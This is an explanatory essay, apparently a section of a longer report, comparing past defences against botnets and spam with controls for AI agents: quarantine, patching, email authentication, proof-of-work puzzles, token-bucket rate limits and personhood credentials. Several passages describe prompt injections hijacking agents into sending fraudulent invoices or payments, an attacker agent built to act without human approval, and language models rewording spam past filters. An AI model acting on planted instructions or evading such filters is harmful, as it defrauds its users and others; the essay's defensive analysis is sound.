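A Dutch experiment published in 2019 measured the effect of one of those practices. Orçun Çetin and colleagues worked with a provider that had 220 customers with Mirai infections. When the provider quarantined customers by restricting their internet access and telling them how to fix the problem, 92 percent of infections were gone within two weeks. An email alone worked no better than no notice. In the groups that received no notice, between 58 and 74 percent of infections also disappeared, so quarantine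 accounts for only part of the 92 percent. Only 5 percent of customers who got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months.

Few providers do this for every infected customer. They pay for the support calls and risk losing the customer, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the infected device would have attacked.

Governments have also tried to make devices harder to infect. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have a unique password or make users set one, and Britain banned shared default passwords in 2024. These rules address the weakness Mirai used, but a camera bought in 2015 may stay online for many years, and its manufacturer may be in another country or out of business.

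Much of the problem remained in 2025, when the internet company Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai's published code, had between one and four million infected devices. Cloudflare measured one Aisuru attack at 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times as large as Mirai's attack on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs nine years earlier. Defenders had closed some routes and police had arrested some operators, but more insecure devices were online than before.

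### What agent providers can do that internet providers could not

An internet provider could see that a customer's camera was infected, but it couldn't repair the camera. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can add a filter, withdraw a malicious add-on or replace the model for all users on the same day, without the users having to do anything. Before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploited, but the fix failed to protect people mainly because they had to install it themselves.

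In the worked example, cutting cleanup from six days to one would reduce R from 3 to 0.5. A model that resists injections better could also lower R. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks, had one-sixth as many failures on direct prompt injections. If the same reduction held for text planted in emails and files, R would again fall from 3 to 0.5.

But the gain may not last, because attackers can change their wording. A manufacturer can permanently remove a factory password, but an injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which is why people use agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* so concludes that no patch removes the vulnerability. The provider of a billion agents should therefore expect to keep issuing fixes, as companies that filter spam do.

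Central control also gives attackers a more valuable target. According to the security company XLab, Aisuru grew sharply in April 2025 after its operators broke into a server that the manufacturer Totolink used to send updates to its routers. The routers installed the malware because they were set up to accept updates from that server. An attack through an agent provider's update system would reach every copy of the agent at once, without having to spread from one agent to another.

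Agent providers may have better reasons to act than internet providers did. A hijacked camera mostly harms strangers, and its owner may never notice. But if a hijacked agent empties its owner's bank account, the owner will complain to the company that supplied it. The incentive is weaker when the agent harms only the plumber's customers, and weaker still if nobody has to pay them back. MacCleery argues that under current US law, probably nobody is liable when an injection gets an agent to send money to a thief.

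### Where the comparison with botnets breaks down

A security camera that contacts thousands of strangers' devices every minute is obviously infected. The plumber's hijacked agent is harder to spot because it normally sends invoices every day, and the false ones differ only in the account number. Any digital signature on them would be valid, because the plumber's agent did send them.

Blocking port 25 worked against botnet spam because spammers needed the port and most households didn't. An equivalent for agents is hard to find because people use their agents to send messages, share files and make payments, and an attack can rely on the same abilities. The closest equivalents are narrower limits. A provider could ask for the user's approval before an agent uploads files to a new destination, or let it email only people the user already knows. But a plumber would have to approve every new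 customer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them.

Suspending an agent also does more harm than suspending a camera did. A person whose agent handles work email, medical appointments and rent may miss something important within a day. If a provider with a billion agents suspected after an outbreak that a tenth of them were hijacked, suspending them all would cut off 100 million people, including some who rely on an agent because of a disability. The Dutch experiment suggests a milder response: the provider could block the agent from sending messages, making payments and saving new memories, but still let the user read their calendar and see what happened. Nobody has published a test of such a quarantine for agents.

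Agents that run on users' own computers are harder to reach. OpenClaw's developers can publish an update, and ClawHub can delete a skill, but neither can make 40,000 or more installations apply the change. Many of those agents depend on a large company's model, and that company could block requests that show signs of an attack. If an agent runs an open model locally, no company can block its requests that way, so its owner has to notice the problem, as owners of computers infected with Conficker had to.

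Attackers can also move their own agents outside a provider's reach. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent that Symantec's researchers captured with a decoy AI service in summer 2026. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included tools for managing botnets and reinfecting cleaned systems. The decoy did not run those tools, so the researchers could not see whether the agent worked.

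The agent looked for other people's poorly protected AI systems and used them to do its reasoning, so the victims paid for the computing and the attackers stayed anonymous. If a victim's system uses a commercial provider, banning the account punishes the victim, and the attackers can switch to another stolen account. If the victim runs an open model, there is no account to ban.

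## What three decades of fighting spam taught

Spammers kept the cost of a message close to zero by sending from hijacked home computers, and criminals who run an agent on stolen AI systems are doing the same thing. Defenders have spent three decades trying to raise the cost of spam or reduce what it earns.

### What one spam message earned

A spam campaign makes money as long as

conversion rate × profit per sale > cost per message

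In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam's conversion rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale, by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. Storm's operators sent orders to infected computers through intermediate machines, eight of which the researchers ran. The researchers changed the links in some of the outgoing spam so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

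| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Online pharmacies paid spammers commissions of about 40 to 50 percent, so a spammer who kept half would break even if sending cost $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million, about 20 times that. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only to maintain their own software.

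The researchers saw about 1.5 percent of Storm's traffic. Scaled up to all of that traffic, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year. They warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and the rate is based on a small sample of 28 sales. But even if it were ten times higher, a message would have earned only a few thousandths of a cent.

### How AI changes the calculation

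AI can raise the conversion rate by tailoring each message to its reader. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test messages to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training.

| Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% |
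| Personalized by a person | 24.2% |

A person needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalized messages, or almost $2.40 per message at a wage of $20 an hour. The AI messages cost less than 3 cents each. At that wage, each click would cost about $10 with messages written by hand and 30 cents with messages written by AI.

Three cents per message is still a lot for bulk advertising. Suppose 10 percent of readers clicked on a personalized pharmacy message, and the same share of visitors bought something as in the Storm campaign. At a profit of $49 per sale, each message would earn 1.3 cents, less than it cost. Theft could earn more. At the same click rate, if one click in a thousand let a criminal steal $2,000, each message would earn 20 cents. Cheap personalization should therefore increase fraud more than it increases advertising.

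*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) similarly found that full automation was always the most profitable way to phish in its model. The model overestimates profits because it leaves out the time attackers spend turning a click into money. Agents could reduce that time too by answering replies and keeping a conversation going for days, which would make smaller thefts worthwhile.

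Criminals were widely using AI to write email by 2025, but mostly not to personalize it. Columbia Engineering reported that year on a study of malicious email caught by a security company. By April, AI had written at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the messages in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier. The lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to fix their grammar and had not changed their strategies. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that 8.6 percent of a sample of real phishing emails were personalized, compared with 75 to 92 percent of those that AI models wrote for the study. Both studies appeared before Muse and Dots.

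### Reading the message

A content filter classifies a message by what it contains. The classic kind learns from mail that people have already sorted. If the word "refinance" appears in 5 percent of spam and 0.05 percent of other mail, finding that word multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 100. The filter combines the evidence from all the words and diverts the message if the odds are high enough.

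Filters worked well against the Storm botnet. When Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to its mailing lists, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Spammers in general responded to filters by varying the wording of their messages and sending more. If a filter stops half of a spammer's messages, the spammer can make up for it by sending twice as many, because each message costs almost nothing.

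Language models are much better than dictionary word swaps at rewording spam to get past filters. In one experiment, dictionary swaps got at most 0.4 percent of spam past SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, while language-model rewrites got up to 73.7 percent past it, at 0.17 cents each. In a personalized phishing campaign by Czybik and colleagues, one university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages, though they note that the sender names could have given the campaign away. As with hacking tasks split into parts, a defender may learn more by comparing messages than by reading each one more closely.

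### Checking the sender

The original design of email let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards, which came into use from the mid-2000s on, let a receiving mail server check it:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
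- **DMARC** checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

DMARC closes a gap in SPF and DKIM by checking that a domain they authenticate matches the one in the address the reader sees. Without it, a scammer could pass SPF for a domain they own while showing the reader a bank's address. But a scammer can still pass all three checks by registering a domain that looks like the bank's, because the checks confirm which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest.

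The main benefit of authenticating email is that a receiver can give each sender a reputation. Early blocklists recorded the network addresses of machines that had sent spam. In 2008, one listed between four and six million addresses at a time. Blocklists stopped a lot of mail, but they also drove spammers to hijack computers with clean records, which helped create the large botnets. A domain that signs its mail can keep its reputation when it moves to another machine, and nobody else can easily use that reputation.

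### Rules for bulk senders

In October 2023, Google announced stricter rules for large senders, with Yahoo's support. Kumaran (2023) explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many legitimate bulk senders had set up their systems so carelessly that attackers could hide among them. The rules took effect in February 2024, and the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* notes that the rules also cover AOL accounts.

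Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same main domain together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing messages.

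Senders should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent, and never let it reach 0.3 percent. For a newsletter delivered to 20,000 Gmail readers, those limits are 20 and 60 complaints. A sender above 0.3 percent can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Since November 2025, Google has enforced its requirements more strictly, including by rejecting some messages outright.

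A spammer could stay under the threshold by sending 4,000 messages a day from each of a hundred domains. The rules seem more useful for getting honest senders to identify themselves, so that the remaining mail stands out. After Gmail introduced an earlier rule in 2022 requiring some form of authentication, its users received 75 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Kumaran.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google's figures that unauthenticated messages fell by 65 percent under the newer rules, or by 265 billion in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, and the figures don't show how much less spam people received, since spammers can authenticate too. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so 265 billion is less than three weeks' worth.

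### Laws and banks

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited advertising by email if the sender is honest about who they are, includes a postal address and stops when the recipient opts out. It overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent in advance. The act gave regulators and internet providers grounds to sue, and honest companies added unsubscribe links. It did much less to stop spammers who already used hijacked computers and hid their identities.

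Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission about a do-not-email list, modeled on the one for telephone calls. In 2004 the commission advised against it, because the commission could not enforce the list without a reliable way to identify senders, and spammers might use it as a source of working addresses. It recommended setting up a way to authenticate senders first.

Payments were a more promising place to intervene. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on the Storm study, said in USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage* that researchers had not understood how attackers made money, and that the researchers' technical measures had played minor roles at best. Savage (2013) describes a project to find bottlenecks by buying the drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software that spam advertised.

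The results, published in 2011, showed that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller who lost a web address could buy another for about a dollar, but getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. During four more months of test purchases, the team found only one bank it had not seen before. Losing an account also hurt sellers because their margins were thin. Savage puts profit at 16.3 percent of revenue, so raising costs by about a fifth would have eliminated it.

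In 2012 Damon McCoy and colleagues reported that when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, banks closed sellers' accounts, and sellers had trouble replacing them. Some sellers began demanding identification to screen out test buyers, which also put off real customers. The method works only when the victim or customer pays through a channel that someone can close, so it does not work against ransomware gangs that ask for cryptocurrency.

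### Postage paid in computing time

If spam exists because sending is nearly free, a small charge per message should stop it. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, instead of paying money, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message. This would barely affect someone who sent a few a day. Adam Back independently developed the best-known version, Hashcash, in 1997.

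A Hashcash sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer tries different trial numbers until the result begins with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Because the address and time are part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse one solution for a million people.

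In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a computer cost a spammer about $1 a day, and that the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and could plausibly do so again. At that price, a spammer who could send more than 2,000 messages a day from each machine would stay in business. Limiting a machine to 2,000 messages a day would require a puzzle that takes 43 seconds to solve.

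They then considered spammers who steal computing time. If spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, cutting spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail would require limiting each computer to 250 messages a day.

| Spammer's machines | Limit per machine per day | Puzzle time | Limit compared with an average honest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 8 times as high |
| Stolen | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 times as high |

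Honest users sent an average of about 60 messages a day per machine, not counting mailing lists. The first ratio is 8 rather than 33 because a spammer would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times as fast as the slowest ones people already own.

The amount of mail honest people send varies by much more than a factor of four or eight. In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the daily limits imposed by the puzzles would have blocked some mail from 0.6 to 1.6 percent of senders. Many people switch on a computer just before sending several messages, while a spammer's machine can work on puzzles all night. When mail is counted by the hour, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5 to 13 percent of senders.

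The Storm measurements weaken the half of this argument that depends on sales. Laurie and Clayton assumed that 0.003 percent of spam led to a sale, about 370 times the rate that Kanich and colleagues later found. At Storm's earnings per message, a spammer paying $1 a day for a machine would have needed to send about 250,000 messages a day from it to break even, and a puzzle that took a third of a second to solve would have prevented that. (Without filters, each message would have earned more, so the puzzle would have had to take longer.) But Storm's operators did not pay for their machines. The calculation for stolen computers, which ruled out a simple version of the scheme, doesn't depend on sales. CircleID reports that Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

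Others tried to rescue the idea by reducing or waiving the work for some senders. Back pointed to a scheme that required a puzzle only for the first contact. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the paper's test covered the puzzle alone, and that such additions might change the numbers but brought many complications. Another proposal set the puzzle's difficulty by reputation, so that established senders had little work to do. Both schemes would have spared most honest people, but they needed a reliable way to recognize a sender, and a receiver who had one could already do much of the filtering without a puzzle.

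### The puzzle returns on the web

Since 2025, many websites have used a similar puzzle to keep out AI crawlers. The best-known tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve one before the site loads. According to *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, written by its developer, the most common crawlers fail because they can't run the code that poses the puzzle. So at first, Anubis worked more by checking for a real browser than by requiring extra computation for each visit.

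Crawlers adapted within months. Scrappey, a company that sells scraping tools, reports that the code-hosting site Codeberg found that Anubis blocked most scraping for several months, but that by August 2025 many bots had learned to solve its puzzles. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux kernel's websites, also saw bots solving puzzles at difficulty 5. At difficulty 6, which takes 16 times as much work on average, only extremely patient people could use the site.

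The puzzles mostly burden people. Zakaria (2026), who had an AI write a tool that gets past Anubis, points out that a crawler can solve one puzzle and reuse the pass, while a person waits several seconds. The encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)* describes security researcher Tavis Ormandy's demonstration that a purpose-built program solves the puzzles faster than an ordinary browser. Old phones are the slowest. Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, adds that many scrapers run on other people's computers, so their operators have little reason to care about the extra work. Laurie and Clayton had made the same point about spammers 20 years earlier.

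Anubis's own documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). Puzzles may still be worthwhile for a small site that wants to stop the cheapest crawlers. They would hardly slow personal agents, because a six-minute wait that drives a person away makes no difference to an agent working overnight.

### What small senders lost

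A new mail server has no reputation. CircleID cites an estimate that a machine that starts sending mail is more than 95 percent likely to be sending spam. A receiver that blocked every new server would therefore usually be right, but it would also block legitimate senders, such as a dentist who has just set up a server for appointment reminders.

Paying a large company whose servers everyone already trusted became easier than running a mail server. Enze Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that a handful of companies had a dominant and growing role in providing email for other organizations. In 2022, the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up his personal mail server after 23 years because large providers kept discarding its messages. Spam was only one reason for the shift. Large providers also offered free storage and maintained the servers.

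Large companies can also set rules for everyone else. In April 2014, Yahoo used DMARC to tell other providers to reject mail from Yahoo addresses if it failed the DMARC check. Mailing lists resend their members' messages from a different server and often change them slightly, so messages that Yahoo users sent to lists began to bounce, and list operators had to change their software. Google now exempts mailing lists from its matching rule.

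The 2024 rules were easier on small senders, many of whom had little to update, according to the email company Mailgun. But more than a third of the senders it surveyed didn't know the rules existed. A school that usually sends a few hundred messages a day could permanently count as a bulk sender after emailing 5,000 parents about a snow closure.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Defenders got good results by targeting the few services that spammers could not easily replace. Some abuse of agents has similar weak points. A reseller of fraudulent AI accounts needs a way to collect money, and a malicious add-on reaches more people through a popular marketplace. But closing merchant accounts won't stop a stalker with one agent, who sells nothing, or affect thousands of tenants who each send an honest complaint.

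The FTC's advice to identify senders before trying to enforce rules against them also applies to agents. A receiving service can't give an agent a reputation if it doesn't know whose agent it is.

Email users have also learned to tolerate some spam, because a stray advertisement does little harm and most phishing messages fail. By Google's count, Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of unwanted mail, which could still let through up to 15 million messages a day. The same success rate would not be good enough against an attack that needs to work only once.

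The largest difference between spam and requests from agents is that hardly anyone wants spam. When enough readers click "report spam", Google has good evidence that the sender is a nuisance. If a city council filtered its mail the same way, it would choose which complaints about itself to receive. Most requests from agents are lawful, and the person who sent them wants an answer, even if the office would rather not receive them.

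Prices also separate spam from ordinary mail better than they separate one agent's request from another's. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would have been about 25 times what Storm's operators earned from each one, while someone who sent 60 messages a day would have paid about half a cent a day. There is no such gap between sound and hopeless claims at a public office, so fees separate them badly.

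Filtering mistakes also do more harm outside email. Someone expecting an email can check the junk folder. If a benefits office diverted applications the same way, a family might wait months for money they were owed, and the office's staff would have little reason to look for the missing application.

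## Rate limits and the identities they depend on

A benefits office can limit how many applications each applicant sends, though it can't discard applications just because it would rather not receive them. A rate limit takes few resources to run because the office doesn't have to judge what a request means or who deserves an answer, but the office does have to know who sent each request.

### The token bucket

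Many services enforce a limit with a method called a token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r new ones an hour until it is full. Every request uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty, the next request has to wait. An account begins any stretch of t hours with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more, so in that time it can make at most

b + rt

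requests. With b at 20 and r at 10, an agent can send 20 requests at once after a quiet spell, but no more than 260 in a day.

A simpler method gives each account 240 requests a day and resets the count at midnight. An agent can then send 480 requests within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. The token bucket allows nearly the same number per day but would let only about 20 through in those minutes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for developers who build on Claude, and notes that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second.

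An actor with k accounts has k buckets, so it can make k(b + rt) requests. Under the limit above, the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese labs used to copy Claude could have sent more than six million requests a day.

### The price of another account

Suppose each request is worth v to an abuser, an account costs c to open, and the service bans it after a time T. Opening one more account pays as long as

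v(b + rT) > c

The cost c can be very low. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices of fake accounts for a year, up to July 2025. Verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of 26 cents with a US phone number, 10 cents with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

Suppose someone earns 5 cents for each fake restaurant review. The review site lets an account post ten reviews at once and five more each day, and it bans fake accounts after ten days.

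| Change | Reviews per account | Earnings | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $3.00 | $0.26 | $2.74 |
| Halve the burst and the daily rate | 30 | $1.50 | $0.26 | $1.24 |
| Ban fake accounts after one day | 15 | $0.75 | $0.26 | $0.49 |
| Ban after one day, and start accounts with an empty bucket | 5 | $0.25 | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
| Accept only phone numbers that cost $4.93 | 60 | $3.00 | $4.93 | −$1.93 |

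Halving the limit leaves the business profitable. Quick bans work much better when new accounts start with an empty bucket, because otherwise each replacement account can post ten reviews at once. An honest newcomer loses little by waiting a few hours to post a first review. Requiring an expensive phone number for each account also makes the business unprofitable, but every honest newcomer has to buy one too.

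None of these changes would stop someone who earned $5 per review, since 60 reviews would bring in $300. They would do even less to stop a stalker, who may need only a dozen searches to find a former partner's address.

Flat-rate subscriptions to AI services give abusers a particularly good return on each account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* reported in July 2025 that one subscriber on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of Claude. If the figure was $20,000, each subscription dollar bought $100 worth of computing, which would leave a reseller a large margin. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that Anthropic cited account sharing, resale and round-the-clock use as reasons for introducing weekly limits.

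Anthropic expected those limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. Most people on the $200 plan could use the mid-sized model of the time for 240 to 480 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so one agent could run nonstop without reaching the cap.

Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) announced a temporary 50 percent increase in its coding agent's weekly limits. In August the company said that the permanent increase, from September 14, would be 25 percent, which Reece (2026) called "actually bad news" because it meant a 17 percent cut from the temporary level. Caps like these ration a company's computing power and may also slow an abuser, but companies don't set them according to how much recipients such as city councils can read.

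Charging the same price for every request removes the reward for splitting work across accounts, because a thousand accounts that make one request each pay as much in total as one account that makes a thousand. A flat fee with a free allowance still rewards splitting, as does a price per request that rises with an account's use.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currencies, which people might exchange for a budget of computing or real-world actions. If anyone can buy more of the currency, the rich can send more requests, just as they can when public offices charge fees. If everyone gets the same free budget, the issuer has to make sure that nobody collects it twice.

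### What a limit can count

A service can count requests by something other than account. Whatever it counts by, one actor can find a way to get a larger allowance, and some honest people will get too small a one.

| Counted by | How one actor gets more | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens more accounts | Families that share one |
| Organization | Registers more companies | Employees whose colleague has used up the allowance |
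| Network address | Rents other people's home connections | Students on one campus network |
| Payment card | Uses virtual or stolen card numbers | People without a card |
| Person | Rents or steals other people's identities | People without documents |
| Computing work | Hijacks other people's machines | Owners of old phones |
| Money | Spends more | People with little of it |

Rate limits that count network addresses can fail because of how addresses are assigned. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, a single home connection usually has at least 2^64 addresses, so a service that limits each one separately has effectively no limit. If it counts the whole block as one, it may treat everyone in a dormitory as a single user. Limits can also count computing work. Puzzles meant to stop spam used this idea and failed for the reason given in the table.

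A service can combine several limits, for example 20 requests per account and 200 per payment card. An actor then has to acquire both more accounts and more cards, which costs more than acquiring more of either alone.

### Two caps on researchers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, announced in August 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher (NIH, 2025). It had evidence that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but it expected the cap to affect few people.

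The total number of NIH applications kept growing. According to *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round. By September it had more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round, with the small-business deadlines still to come. Reviewers in most meetings will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications, instead of the usual half. NIH doesn't give a cause for the rise, and a lapse in government funding had disrupted review meetings in late 2025, so the record number is not clear evidence of AI's effect.

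A cap on heavy users may hardly affect the total volume. Suppose 20,000 researchers send one application each and another 50 send 20 each, for 21,000 altogether. A cap of six per researcher removes 700 applications, or about 3 percent. If AI then makes writing so much easier that each of the 20,000 sends two, the total rises to 40,300 with everyone still within the cap.

Researchers can also spread applications among colleagues. UC Davis advises those near the limit to think carefully about whom they list as a lead on each proposal. This is sensible planning, and it lets a laboratory with five senior scientists send 30 applications a year.

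arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced a cap on October 1, 2026. Each submitter may now send two papers a calendar month and have three in progress at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the policy a stopgap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly double the number two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators.

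Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that the preprint server received 42,152 submissions in October, with the cap in force. The total was 4 percent higher than in September, or 1 percent higher per day, since October is a day longer. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the cap, but the cap did not reverse the growth.

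Total submissions may be the wrong measure of whether the cap works. Even in a month with record submissions, the cap would be useful if it shortened moderation delays. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

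The blogger telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get around the submission cap by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the submitter. Avasthi (2026) objects on behalf of productive, honest researchers. Someone whose agents run analyses overnight can now get from one result to the next in days, and even rejected papers count toward the cap. Avasthi complains that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science people can publish each month. But moderators' time was scarce before the cap too, and without a limit the people who submit most would take up most of it.

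### Long requests, heavy users and patient ones

Rate limits don't restrict the length of requests. Schmitz and colleagues point out that they are unlikely to help an office whose requests have become more complex. A cap of one submission per person would have let through the German court filings of more than 4,000 pages. It might even encourage long filings, since someone with five complaints who can submit only once has a reason to combine them.

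A cap on submissions could be partly an improvement for arXiv. Some authors had been splitting one study into several thin papers, and a cap gives them a reason to combine them, though each combined paper will take a moderator longer to check.

A provider can limit length directly. Anthropic sets per-minute limits on the number of requests a developer makes, the amount of text they send, and the amount Claude writes back. A public office could similarly limit how many pages each person submits a year, but pages are a crude measure of work. A two-page letter that raises a dozen legal points can take longer to answer than 50 pages of receipts.

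Setting a limit near average use also blocks the wrong people, because honest use is uneven. Someone looking for a job may send 60 applications in a week and then none for two years. A cap of two requests a day would block that person, but an abuser with a hundred accounts could stay within it on each account and still send 73,000 requests a year.

A large bucket with a slow refill suits the job seeker better. With b at 60 and r at one a day, the applications can all go out at once, and an account that runs constantly is eventually limited to one request a day. But each new account would then give an abuser another 60 requests. The service can avoid this by letting a bucket's size grow with the account's age and record, though this favors established customers over newcomers.

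Limits can also slow trial and error. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who learned from which requests the service blocked. This attacker eventually succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one with a fixed pattern. A cap on attempts interferes with that learning only if the attacker can't easily continue from a new account.

### Why someone has to vouch for identities

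In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur examined whether a network without a central authority could prevent one actor from posing as many. He named such fake identities Sybil, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers by making each one prove it has a resource such as computing power, storage or bandwidth. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an actor with a thousand times that machine's resources can pose as a thousand participants.

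Even this bound holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the actor can use the same machine to pass it for any number of identities, one after another. A service with a billion users would have to test all of them simultaneously, and repeat the test to check that they still had the resources.

The participant could instead accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. But once enough fake identities have been accepted, they can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among participants.

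Most services do have an authority, because the company that runs them decides who gets an account. The result still means the company needs either reliable outside evidence or a requirement for each account that an abuser can't meet by reusing what they spent on another. arXiv uses supervised vouching. Gault reports that since January 2026 a new author has needed an endorsement from an existing one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. A few colluding authors could endorse many false ones, but arXiv can at least see who endorsed whom.

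### Proving that an account belongs to one person

The simplest evidence from outside is a passport, but a passport tells every website who its visitor is. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described personhood credentials, which would show that a user is a real person who has not already signed up, without showing which person. One version works as follows:

1. A person visits an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that the person is real and has not already received a credential.
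2. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid credentials and never sees the secret one.
3. When the person signs up to a website, the phone combines the secret key with the website's name and runs the result through a hash function. The output is the person's pseudonym on that site.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the pseudonym comes from some key on the list without revealing which one.

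The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same site, so a review site can apply one rate limit to them however many agents they run. They get a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't match the two pseudonyms by comparing records. The issuer can't tell where people use their credentials.

Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that no single one controls access. If ten issuers each give a person one credential, that person can have ten pseudonyms on a site. A limit on each pseudonym then allows the person ten times the stated amount, but still caps their total use.

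### Tokens that nobody can trace

A website that only needs to limit visits may not need its visitors to have lasting pseudonyms. With an anonymous token, a visitor proves to one party that they qualify for an allowance and uses it somewhere else, and nobody can connect the two events.

The method goes back to blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the 1980s. In one common version, the issuer has a public number e, a private number d, and a modulus n, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back, modulo n. The user's device picks a random number x to serve as the token, and another random number u to hide it. It sends the issuer

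x × u^e

The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives x^d × u, and returns it. The device divides by u to get x^d, a valid signature on x. The issuer has never seen x, so it can't recognize the token later. A website can check the signature with the public number e, and it records each x so that nobody can use the same token twice. If the issuer signs only 20 tokens per person per day, nobody gets more than 20 visits from each day's tokens.

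The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published standards for such tokens in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass. Apple had built a version into its devices in 2022 to spare people the picture puzzles that websites use to detect bots. Apple vouches for the device without learning which website requested the token, and the token's issuer learns the website but not the device.

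Issuing tokens one at a time is cumbersome for an agent that makes thousands of requests. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed rate-limiting agents by using newer credentials that a user can show up to N times. Each time, the user's device computes a tag from its secret key and a counter, and proves that the counter lies between 1 and N. A user who goes past N must reuse a counter value, which produces a tag the website has already seen.

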